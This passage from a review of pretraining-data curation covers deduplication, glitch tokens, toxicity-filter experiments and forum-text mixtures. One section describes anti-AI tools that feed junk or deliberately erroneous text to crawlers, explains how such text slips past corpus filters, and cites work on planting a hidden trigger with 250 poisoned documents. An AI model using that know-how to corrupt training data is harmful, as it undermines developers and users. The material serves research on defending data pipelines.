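Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested more directly whether the number of copies indicates quality. They sampled 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in four ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample. Guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, would score about 25%.

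| How they chose the sample | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of copies, kept or dropped together | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of every page, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| A random sample of all pages | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy each of pages with at least seven copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Training on many copies gave the worst result, but choosing pages that had many copies on the web and using each page once gave the best average. The random sample did well for a similar reason. It took about 3.6% of the corpus, so few pages appeared twice, but a page with seven copies had about a 23% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 3.6% for a page with only one copy.

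Some developers now keep one copy of each page, record how many there were, and use that number to decide how often to repeat the page in training. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports clearly better results from this method than from deduplication alone. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus in more than 1,000 languages. In most of the languages its developers checked, their filters rejected unusually many of the pages with no copies and of the most copied pages. They therefore repeated pages with an intermediate number of copies up to ten times, which improved the models.

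*K2-V2* (2025) reports on a released model whose developers instead gave the greatest weight to pages with more than 1,000 copies, though they call duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality". The disagreement has little practical effect because those pages made up less than 0.01% of the model's training text.

Deduplication can still help when a corpus is small. *Primus* (2025) selected 1.21 billion tokens about cybersecurity from FineWeb, of which only 0.23 billion remained after deduplication. A model trained on the deduplicated tokens did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original selection. That random sample was about a fifth of a heavily duplicated collection, so it probably contained many more repeats than Fang and colleagues' sample did.

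Weighting pages by their number of copies could give forum threads less weight, because a thread usually appears on only one site, while a news article may appear on fifty. If people are still replying to a thread, its text may also change so much between crawls that the program does not count the versions as copies. The studies give results for whole corpora, so we cannot tell from them how much forum text this affects.

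### Spam, quotations and shared answers on forums

Spammers paste the same advertisement into many forum threads, but regular users also repeat running jokes, quote paragraphs to dispute them, and repost answers that solved someone's problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025) similarly notes that some text recurs across the web because it is a template, and some because readers thought it worth reposting.

The number of copies helps separate these cases. When Wang and colleagues inspected repeated passages, the most frequent were mainly menus, licence notices, advertisements and automatic messages. Passages with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts. Long repeated passages were also more likely than short ones to be templates or direct copies.

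They designed a rule around these findings. If a passage of L characters occurs C times in the corpus, the rule first calculates

g = C × 0.97^(C − 1),

and then keeps

1 + (g − 1) × (1 − L/512)

copies, rounded up. It always keeps at least one, and it keeps only one if the passage has 512 characters or more. To avoid leaving pages full of small holes, it deletes surplus text only in stretches of at least 100 characters. The table applies the rule to invented forum passages, treating each passage as a single unit.

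| Passage | Characters | Copies in the corpus | Copies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph quoted once in a reply | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Helpful answer that people repost | 300 | 30 | 6 |
| Apartment advertisement | 240 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Signature, alone between original posts | 55 | 500 | 500 |

The rule keeps the quotation, so a reader can still see what the reply is about. It removes nearly all the advertisements. It leaves the signature, which is too short to delete but takes up little space.

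Wang and colleagues compared this rule with other methods by training models of about 30 billion parameters on versions of FineWeb-Edu. The scores are averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The last three methods start from the corpus with near-duplicate pages removed.

| Method | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
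| Remove near-copies of pages | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| Also keep one copy of each repeated passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| Also remove exact repeated strings, one part of the corpus at a time | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| Also apply the rule based on frequency and length | 905 billion | 52.90 |

The gap between the last two methods is too small to mean much. Keeping a single copy of every repeated passage deleted over 100 billion more tokens than the new rule and scored 0.76 points lower. This result favours leaving some repetition in place, though none of the eight tests measures how well a model follows a discussion. The rule also cannot distinguish correct answers from popular mistakes.

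### Usernames and gambling phrases in model vocabularies

Repeated text can leave traces in a released model even if developers filter it out of the training data. Before training, developers build the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that it can read and produce. Most use byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. The program repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Any string that occurs often enough can therefore become one token, even if it is meaningless.

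On Reddit's r/counting forum, people take turns posting the next number, and after almost a decade they had nearly reached 5 million. In early 2023, researcher Matthew Watkins noticed that several tokens that caused errors in ChatGPT, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", were the names of people who posted there. Six of them were in the top ten of the forum's list of contributors, according to press coverage quoted in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023). Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* shows GPT-4 returning "jndl" or "JDL" when prompted to repeat " davidjl". The string likely comes from the name of a user who had made 163,477 posts on r/counting.

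A comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, the post that first described these tokens, suggests that the program made the names tokens because they were so common in a collection of Reddit comments, and that developers later filtered out comments containing little more than a number. The model stores a list of numbers for each token and learns useful values from text that contains it. If the token never occurs in training, those values remain close to arbitrary, and the model cannot interpret it reliably.

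This account comes from people outside OpenAI, but the available counts support it. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists "TheNitromeFan" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" as occurring zero times in an open copy of GPT-2's training text, although both are in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes the same mismatch between vocabulary and training text in many other models.

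Removing the counting posts was reasonable, since they teach a model almost nothing, but it should have been done before the vocabulary was built. Google avoided this mistake with T5 by building its vocabulary from the filtered corpus.

Spam has had a larger effect on OpenAI's Chinese vocabulary. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined every token in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted. Gambling phrases such as "everyday lottery" made up 27.7% of all the tokens examined, and adult content 13.2%. The older GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens of this length, and the share was 1% or less in the vocabularies of the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. OpenAI kept the GPT-4o vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5.

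GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens and repeated 54.2%, compared with 88.0% and 96.0% for normal tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, explained 72.2% and repeated all of them. The phrases are therefore not especially hard to repeat, and most of GPT-4o's difficulty seems to come from giving each one its own token.

The cause may differ from that of the Reddit names. When given one polluted token, the models often produce others of the same kind, so they must have learned to associate them. Zhang and colleagues think the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from post-training. They give an example of how spam gets into a corpus from mC4, a multilingual version of C4. A page from a Chinese news site was mostly ordinary news, but its top and bottom were full of spam, and one gambling phrase occurred 67 times. A page-level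 filter could remove the spam only by deleting the news as well.

### Text made to spoil training data

Some opponents of AI now serve junk to web crawlers on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines three tools for doing this. Poison Fountain supplies fluent technical text and computer code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes produces text in which neighbouring words fit together but the whole makes no sense, while Iocaine's pages contain little more than titles, strings of words and links.

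The researchers ran samples through reconstructions of three filtering pipelines. The table shows the share of each kind of text that survived, with ordinary text for comparison.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
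| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages from the finished FineWeb corpus | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed FineWeb and C4 more often than pages in the Common Crawl sample did, but only 28.1% of that sample was in English. If all the pages that passed were in English, about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb and 54% passed C4. By that measure, FineWeb removed Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary English pages, and C4 removed both at about the same rate.

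Most of FineWeb's deletions came from Gopher's rule that most words must contain a letter. That rule deleted real technical documentation even more often than it deleted this text. FineWeb did not delete any of the text for its errors, which the researchers found in 69.6% of the text documents they checked.

DCLM let very little junk through, but it kept only 1.2% of the pages from FineWeb, a smaller share than the 2.0% it kept from Nepenthes. On its own, DCLM's quality classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

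The researchers built their own maze of nonsense pages, and 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. Neatly punctuated forum spam can get through the filters for the same reason.

Deduplication worked better against tools that reuse their pages. One blogger's homemade maze accounted for 179 of the captures in Common Crawl, but those captures contained only 55 different texts. Poison Fountain generates a new text for every request, and all 14 of its captures were different.

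So far, little of this junk seems to have reached finished corpora. Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from the three sources that the researchers traced through Reddit in the first half of 2026, and another 4,353 from sites run by Iocaine's developer. They found one Nepenthes page in two 2025 crawls, which supplied more than 443 million FineWeb documents. The paper cites earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. But an attacker had designed those documents to teach one specific response, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary from page to page. The researchers did not train models to measure the effect of these errors.

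## Training runs that remove toxic text

Audits show that toxicity filters delete many harmless pages, but only ablations can show whether a model is worse without those pages. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered text. The models are small by today's standards, but the researchers tried many filters and measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of filtering.

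### Toxicity cutoffs on C4

Longpre and colleagues started with a version of C4 made without its word-list filter. They scored every document with Perspective API, deleted those above a cutoff and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which deleted only the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06).

The researchers tested knowledge by training each model further on one set of questions and answers, then testing it on about 30 other sets. To test whether the models could recognise toxic text, they trained them further on labelled examples of hateful and offensive writing. To test whether the models produced toxic text, they skipped the extra training, had each model continue the same prompts many times, and scored the results with Perspective. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

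| Filter | Text kept | Answering questions (points) | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Cutoff 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Cutoff 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Cutoff 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Cutoff 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2% | −52.1% |

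The filters greatly reduced toxic output but only slightly reduced knowledge. With the strictest filter, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 41.8% to 19.8% for harmless prompts and from 84.6% to 55.0% for toxic prompts.

Filtering out toxic text reduced models' ability to recognize it mainly on the hardest tests. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the strictest filter lowered the score on a set of deliberately difficult examples from 84.2 to 75.6. The score on ToxiGen, a set of subtle statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Models trained with the inverse filter recognized toxic text best on every test, so a developer building a moderation tool might want to keep hostile text and delete some of the blandest.

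Filtering with C4's word list cut toxic output by 25.6% and kept 79% of the text. Filtering with the Perspective classifier at a cutoff of 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction and kept 86%. This suggests that classifiers remove less text than word lists for a similar reduction in toxic output, though the test favours the classifier because Perspective also scored the output.

### Possible causes of the losses

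The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on a single recognition test, though their averages are almost the same. A change of 0.2 or 0.7 points in the table therefore means little. Question-answering scores fall steadily as the filter becomes stricter, which is more convincing.

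A second problem is that a stricter filter leaves less text. Longpre and colleagues trained every model for 88,064 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 185 billion tokens. C4 without its word list contains about 198 billion tokens, so the unfiltered model trained on most of its corpus once. The model with 61% of the text would have gone through its corpus about one and a half times, so its training text was less varied.

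The experiment did not include a model trained on C4 with 39% of the text deleted at random, so we cannot tell how much of the 2.7-point loss comes from having less text and how much from losing toxic text in particular. The inverse filter result suggests that the amount of text is not the only factor, since the model improved even though the filter removed 8% of the text.

The filters also deleted much text that was not abusive. Documents that Perspective scored as highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as the C4 average, and a separate classifier rated them as better written than documents with low toxicity. Among the 22 sources in The Pile, books had the most profane and sexual content. A filter that deletes whole documents can therefore remove novels along with abusive threads, and the results do not show which loss harmed the models.

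The models' size is another reason for caution, because Mohri and colleagues found that filtering eventually stopped helping larger models. They did not test toxicity filters separately, so removing toxic text could harm a commercial model more or less than it harmed these models.

The last problem is that Perspective was used both to filter the training documents and to score the results. A model could learn to avoid words that Perspective scores as toxic without becoming less hostile. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues checked this with human raters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). At DeepMind, they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the usual version of C4, after removing documents with Perspective scores above cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

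| Model | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of C4 | 44% | 87% |
| Trained on 85% of documents | 28% | 63% |
| Trained on 57% of documents | 20% | 56% |
| Trained on 22% of documents | 17% | 41% |
| Trained on all of C4, with filtered output | 5% | 31% |

The human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic overall, so the improvement was real. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic were false positives. Of the strictest model's continuations with scores above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective therefore probably overestimated how much toxicity remained.

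The last row of the table shows an alternative that takes less work. The researchers left the training text alone, had the model write up to four continuations, and used a separate classifier to choose one with a low toxicity score. This reduced toxic output more than deleting 78% of the training documents did. However, it requires extra computing for each answer, and anyone who can download the model can switch the classifier off.

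The cutoffs in these two studies are not comparable. Welbl and colleagues removed 15% of C4's documents at 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of their text at the more lenient cutoff of 0.3. Part of the difference is that the second corpus had not been filtered with the word list, so it contained more toxic pages. The rest may come from how each team scored long pages, which matters a lot for forum threads.

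### Quality filters and whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model, which gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 worked best, raising the average question-answering score by 2.5 points. Stricter filtering helped less, but keeping only 46% of the text still raised the average by 0.7 points, so deleting text is not harmful in itself if enough of it is junk.

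The quality filters also increased toxic output, by between 7.3% and 11.1%. One possible reason is that they tend to keep text from books, which contain plenty of swearing and sex. But this doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, by 9.7%.

The increase may also be partly due to the choice of baseline. The paper compares the quality-filtered models with one of its two sets of scores for unfiltered C4. With the other set, the increases shrink to between 3% and 6%. The evidence that quality filtering does not reduce toxicity is stronger than the evidence that it increases toxicity.

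In another set of runs, the researchers removed one group of sources at a time from The Pile. The table shows the effects of the removals most relevant here.

| Group removed | Share of text removed | Answering questions (points) | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1% | +0.4 | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +4.2% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −6.2% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 | −5.2% |
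| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −2.1% |

The first row is not good evidence that models do slightly better without forums, because the "social" group consists of Hacker News, technical chat logs, film and video subtitles, Enron emails, and European Parliament proceedings. Stack Exchange, a much more typical source of forum answers, is in the group for code and mathematics, and many other forum pages are presumably in Common Crawl.

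The average of +0.4 also combines large changes in both directions. Without the social sources, scores rose by 3.5 points on academic questions and fell by 3.7 on questions based on web pages. The loss of conversation may not explain the fall, because scores on web questions fell in all nine runs, including by 3.1 points when the researchers removed code and mathematics. Either every source helps with these questions or the model trained on the full Pile happened to do unusually well on them. We cannot tell which with only one run for each mixture.

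### Why Dolma's stricter filter gave better results

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report what looks like the opposite result. Dolma is an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers trained two fastText classifiers on public comments labelled for toxicity, one to find hate and the other sexual or otherwise explicit content. They then removed flagged sentences from web pages instead of deleting whole pages.

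They compared two cutoffs by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. The filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text at a cutoff of 0.4 and 29.1% to 34.9% at 0.0004. The stricter cutoff generally gave better results on eight tests of knowledge and common sense, whereas Longpre and colleagues saw scores fall as they removed more text.

The most obvious difference is the unit of deletion. Dolma's filter can remove an insult from a thread and leave the arguments, which a page-level filter cannot do. Rathi and Radford (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to keep models from learning medicine. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering documents. Hostility may behave differently, because a model can be hostile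 without knowing any particular facts.

The experiments also differed in how much text they had. Dolma's developers had over two trillion tokens of web text, so even after deleting a third of it, they could train a small model on 150 billion tokens without repeating any. In the C4 experiment, every deletion meant more repetition. Dolma's result may therefore show that the remaining text was better on average, while the C4 result also includes the effect of having less text.

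Dolma's web text also contained more junk than C4 before toxicity filtering. Its developers compared their toxicity filters with a baseline that had not yet gone through either those filters or their quality rules, while most menus, fragments and error messages had already been removed from C4.

The stricter Dolma filter probably removed a lot of this junk. Its extra deletions, about a quarter of all the text, had toxicity scores between 0.0004 and 0.4. The classifiers rated most of these sentences much more likely harmless than toxic, so if deleting them improved the model, it was probably not because they were hateful. Perhaps ordinary prose scores extremely close to zero and anything odd, including spam, scores slightly higher. Soldaini and colleagues found that their toxicity, quality and duplicate filters mostly removed different text, but the toxicity filters may still have caught junk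 that the quality rules missed.

Finally, the two teams tested their models differently. Dolma's developers gave their models multiple-choice questions without further training. Longpre and colleagues first trained theirs on questions and answers, and many of their tests required a model to find an answer in a passage. Neither team tested whether a model could follow an argument between several people.

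Differences in the supply of text and its starting quality seem sufficient to explain much of the conflict between the results, and differences in the unit of deletion may explain some of the rest. To separate these effects, someone would have to apply one classifier to one corpus, remove equal amounts of text by sentence, by page and at random, and train several models on each version. Until then, Dolma's results are not a good reason to delete whole threads for toxicity, because its filter didn't delete whole threads.

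Its developers chose a cutoff of 0.4 instead of the better-scoring one because they needed at least two trillion tokens, and the filters together would have removed too much text. They applied the same toxicity filters to Reddit posts, which they collected separately, and excluded 26,123 banned or sexually explicit sections of the site. They also dropped comments with fewer than three net votes, partly because they thought low-scoring comments were more likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges.

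### Text by and about minorities

Toxicity filtering can reduce a model's quality more for some people than it does on average. The audits showed that toxicity classifiers often give high scores to African American English and to harmless mentions of minorities. Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering with such a classifier made a model worse at predicting this text.

The researchers measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. Training on the strictest version of C4 raised loss by 0.17 on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones. This means the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on the least toxic documents and 59% less on the most toxic. If the only problem had been a shortage of text, we would expect loss to rise more evenly.

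Filtering also made the model worse at predicting harmless text about people. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering increased the loss more for sentences about female actors. It also increased the loss more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for sentences about European Americans. The largest increase was for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

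The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English, compared with 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. This matters for forums because forum posts are much more like tweets than like Wikipedia articles. A model that predicts a dialect badly will probably be worse at understanding questions written in it, though the researchers did not test this directly.

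The filter also benefited people who write in African American English. When the researchers used tweets in the dialect as prompts, human raters gave the unfiltered model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for the model trained with the strictest filter. For White-aligned English, the average fell from 0.10 to 0.04. However, filtering also made the model worse at modeling African American English.

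This experiment used extremely low cutoffs. The strictest one removed 78% of C4's documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Developers are unlikely to filter that heavily for toxicity alone. The gaps were smaller at milder cutoffs, and a less biased classifier might reduce them further.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 made less toxic after pretraining. One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Others used a classifier or a second model to steer it away from toxic words, or chose the least toxic of ten outputs.

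Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification with another steering method, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English. At that method's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

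That last figure comes from an extreme setting, so it is weak evidence about normal use. But Xu and colleagues controlled their comparison between dialects better than Welbl and colleagues did. They used tweets in African American English and equivalent versions in White-aligned English, so differences in subject cannot explain the gap. Human judges also found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English.

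Xu and colleagues blame biases in the labelled comments that all these methods use, which they say teach a model to avoid the dialect and the groups along with the abuse. A filter applied before pretraining can inherit the same biases from its classifier. The size of the effect may be quite different, though, because Xu and colleagues altered a finished model rather than its original training text.

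### What developers chose

Toxicity filters were less common than quality filters. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models released up to early 2023. All had some kind of quality filter, but only four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM) had a filter for toxic or sexual text.

Meta decided against further filtering of Llama 2's training data. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure" from removing too much text. It also expected a model that had seen toxic text to need fewer examples when its developers later trained it to behave safely. Meta reports observing this in practice, and warns developers not to release products based on the model without such training.

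These reasons fit the evidence on recognition and on minority text fairly well. They also depend on later training suppressing the hostility. Experiments that deliberately add hostile text test this more directly.

Meta estimated that about 0.2% of Llama 2's English training documents were toxic. But it scored each document by averaging the scores of its lines, which hides a few vicious posts in a long thread. The share of documents containing some abuse must be higher.

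The unfiltered text had no clear effect on how toxic the base models were. On prompts from ToxiGen, between 21% and 26% of Llama 2's outputs were toxic, depending on the model's size, compared with 22% to 23% for the first Llama models. Meta suggested that light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals. The evidence for this is weak because scores varied as much within one family of models as between families. The two Falcon models, for example, scored 15% and 23%.

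Other developers argue for removing hostile text because a model trained on it may produce more of it, which makes the model unsuitable for business use (*Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*, 2024). The experiments support the claim that base models trained on hostile text produce more of it. They do not show that filtering the training data is the best remedy, because filtering the model's output worked better in Welbl and colleagues' tests.

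Meta later filtered more for Llama 3. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that the company removed text from blocklisted web addresses, as FineWeb's developers did for their corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Llama 3 and Google's Gemini among the models whose developers say they filter according to a safety policy. We cannot tell from such a description whether a forum thread with one insult would be kept.

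The case for filtering dangerous knowledge may be stronger than the case for filtering rudeness. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats produced models that still lacked knowledge of the subject even after people tampered with them. The paper contrasts this with toxicity, where filtering does not seem to offer lasting protection. It hypothesizes that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, but can pick up a hostile manner without them. If correct, this would explain why a developer might filter dangerous knowledge heavily and toxic text lightly.

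Apertus has one of the better-documented toxicity filters among recent open models. A group led by the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL released the first version of the model in September 2025. According to *Apertus* (2025), they trained a classifier for each of nine languages, mostly on the data from *Toxicity of the Commons*. They counted an example as toxic if it showed any sign of violence, abuse, or bias concerning race, gender, religion or disability. They deleted the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

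Removing a fixed percentage of the text limits how much a developer can lose, unlike using a score cutoff such as 0.3. But a fixed percentage removes the same share whether a language's web pages are mostly civil or full of abuse.

Much of the English text did not go through this filter. The developers exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, two corpora selected for educational value, because they considered them filtered enough already. FineWeb-Edu supplied all the English web text in the first stage of pretraining, and DCLM-Edu supplied it in the last two. The developers also exempted code and mathematics.

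Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the group kept the same toxicity filters for the next version. DCLM-Edu made up 47.5% of the text-only data in the first two stages of that model's additional pretraining. If DCLM-Edu was still exempt, nearly half of that text was not filtered for toxicity. Hostile forum threads would still be scarce in it, because the educational classifier rejects most forum discussion, civil or hostile.

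## Training runs that vary quality filtering and the share of forum text

Training a model only on forum text is the most direct way to measure what that text contributes. Myntti and colleagues trained separate models of 1.71 billion parameters on forum text and on each of eleven other kinds of English web text, for 100 billion tokens each. They averaged each model's scores on nine multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense. They also trained a model on a random sample of the whole corpus.

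| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5 |
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to text | 44.7 |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1 |
| Informational text | 43.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 |
| News alone | 41.8 |
| Advertising and other persuasion | 39.3 |
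| Machine translation | 37.4 |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

Opinion text (reviews, opinion blogs and sermons) came fourth, almost level with how-to text. The researchers had not expected it to do so well. People argue for their views on opinion pages as well as on forums, so argument itself probably did not hold the discussion model back. That model may have done worse because a thread starts afresh with every post, while a blog post develops a single view in continuous prose, but the study did not test this.

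The news model did worse than the discussion model, although several filters in Lucy and colleagues' audit kept news sites more often than sites on any other topic. A filter can therefore keep more of the text that is poor training material by these tests.

The models' rankings also vary widely between tests, which the averages don't show. The how-to model was among the best at questions about handling physical objects but among the worst on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The nine-test average counts MMLU once. If each subject counts as a separate test, the discussion model overtakes the how-to model, with an average of 29.8% against 29.4%.

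### Adding discussion to a mixture

Developers rarely train on one kind of text, so the effect of adding forum pages to a mixture matters more than the effect of training on them alone. Myntti and colleagues combined several of the better kinds of text in equal shares, then added others one at a time. Each model still trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Mixture | Share of each part | Average of nine tests | Average with MMLU subjects counted separately |
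|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive-informational, how-to and descriptive text | 33.3% | 46.6 | 32.1 |
| Opinion added | 25% | 47.5 | 33.2 |
| Narrative also added | 20% | 47.2 | 32.0 |
| Discussion also added | 16.7% | 46.4 | 32.5 |
| Interviews and speeches also added | 14.3% | 46.5 | 32.5 |

Adding opinion text raised the nine-test average by 0.9 points, and adding discussion text lowered it by the same amount. The model trained with opinion text but no discussion text also beat the 46.6 scored by a model trained on FineWeb.

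The loss from adding discussion has two possible explanations. Forum text may harm the abilities that the tests measure, or it may only displace other text. Myntti and colleagues added about 17 billion tokens of discussion and removed the same amount of other text, so the four parts of the best mixture fell from 80% of the training text to 67%. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

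A rough calculation suggests that dilution alone may not account for the whole loss. If a mixture's score were the average of its parts' separate scores, adding discussion would lower it by 0.3 points, but it fell by 0.9. That assumption is too simple, though, because all of these mixtures scored higher than the average of their parts. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers trained each mixture only once. Interviews and speeches scored lower than discussion when used alone, yet adding them raised the average slightly.

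The result also depends on how the tests are weighted. Adding discussion raised the average by half a point when MMLU's subjects were counted separately. The two averages imply that the MMLU score rose by about 0.7 points, while scores on the other eight tests fell by an average of about 1.1 points.

None of the nine tests requires a model to follow a conversation or judge an argument. The closest is Social IQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Each question has one correct answer, and none describes a disagreement.

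### Whole threads or single posts

Soldaini and colleagues tested how to prepare forum text when they added Reddit to Dolma. They had 378 million posts from December 2005 to March 2023. Because people can reply to any earlier comment, threads branch, and there are several ways to turn a thread into a single sequence of text.

One experiment compared three ways of dividing forum threads into documents, using models of 1.2 billion parameters. The first made every post a separate document. The second joined the comments from a thread into a dialogue but kept the opening post separate. The third put the opening post and all its comments into one document. Separate posts gave the best results on the experiment's eight tests.

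They suspect that the artificial formatting used to join the posts harmed training, but they did not investigate this. If they are right, the result reflects their formatting more than the value of conversation. The tests also resembled those in the register study, so they would not have detected any skill at following replies.

For the finished corpus, they also removed comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. In the invented rent thread, the eight careful arguments average 150 words, or roughly 900 characters, so they would pass. The advertisements, the insults and both insulting arguments would be too short, so this rule would remove the spam and hostility without a classifier. But it would also remove every other short reply, including the firsthand report about rents near the station. The eight surviving arguments would become separate documents, with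 nothing to show that one answers another.

### Searching for the best share of forum text

Wettig and colleagues partly avoided the dilution problem by varying the shares of all 24 page formats at once. They trained 512 tiny models of 50 million parameters each on random mixtures of formats, fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the mixture, and used it to search for the best mixture. This method compares discussion with whatever else could take its place, whereas the register study added discussion to a fixed list.

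They searched for mixtures suited to MMLU, to HellaSwag (a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage), and to both together.

| Format | Share of corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forums and comment sections | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
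| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The best amount of forum text differed even between two standard tests. For MMLU, the best share of discussion was slightly higher than in the original corpus, but for HellaSwag it was little more than half the original share. The mixture for both tests together cut discussion by a quarter and more than tripled question-and-answer pages.

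The 8.7% figure is weak evidence that discussion helps with MMLU, because the search slightly penalized mixtures that strayed from the corpus's own proportions. A format that made no difference would tend to stay near its original share. The researchers also warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. However, on 50 held-out mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings agreed well, with correlations of about 0.9.

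They then trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. The format mixture for both tests raised the average over nine tests from 51.6 to 53.4, and combining it with a similar mixture of topics raised it to 54.6. Many shares changed at once, so it is unclear from these gains whether reducing the share of discussion text helped or hurt.

### What quality filters add

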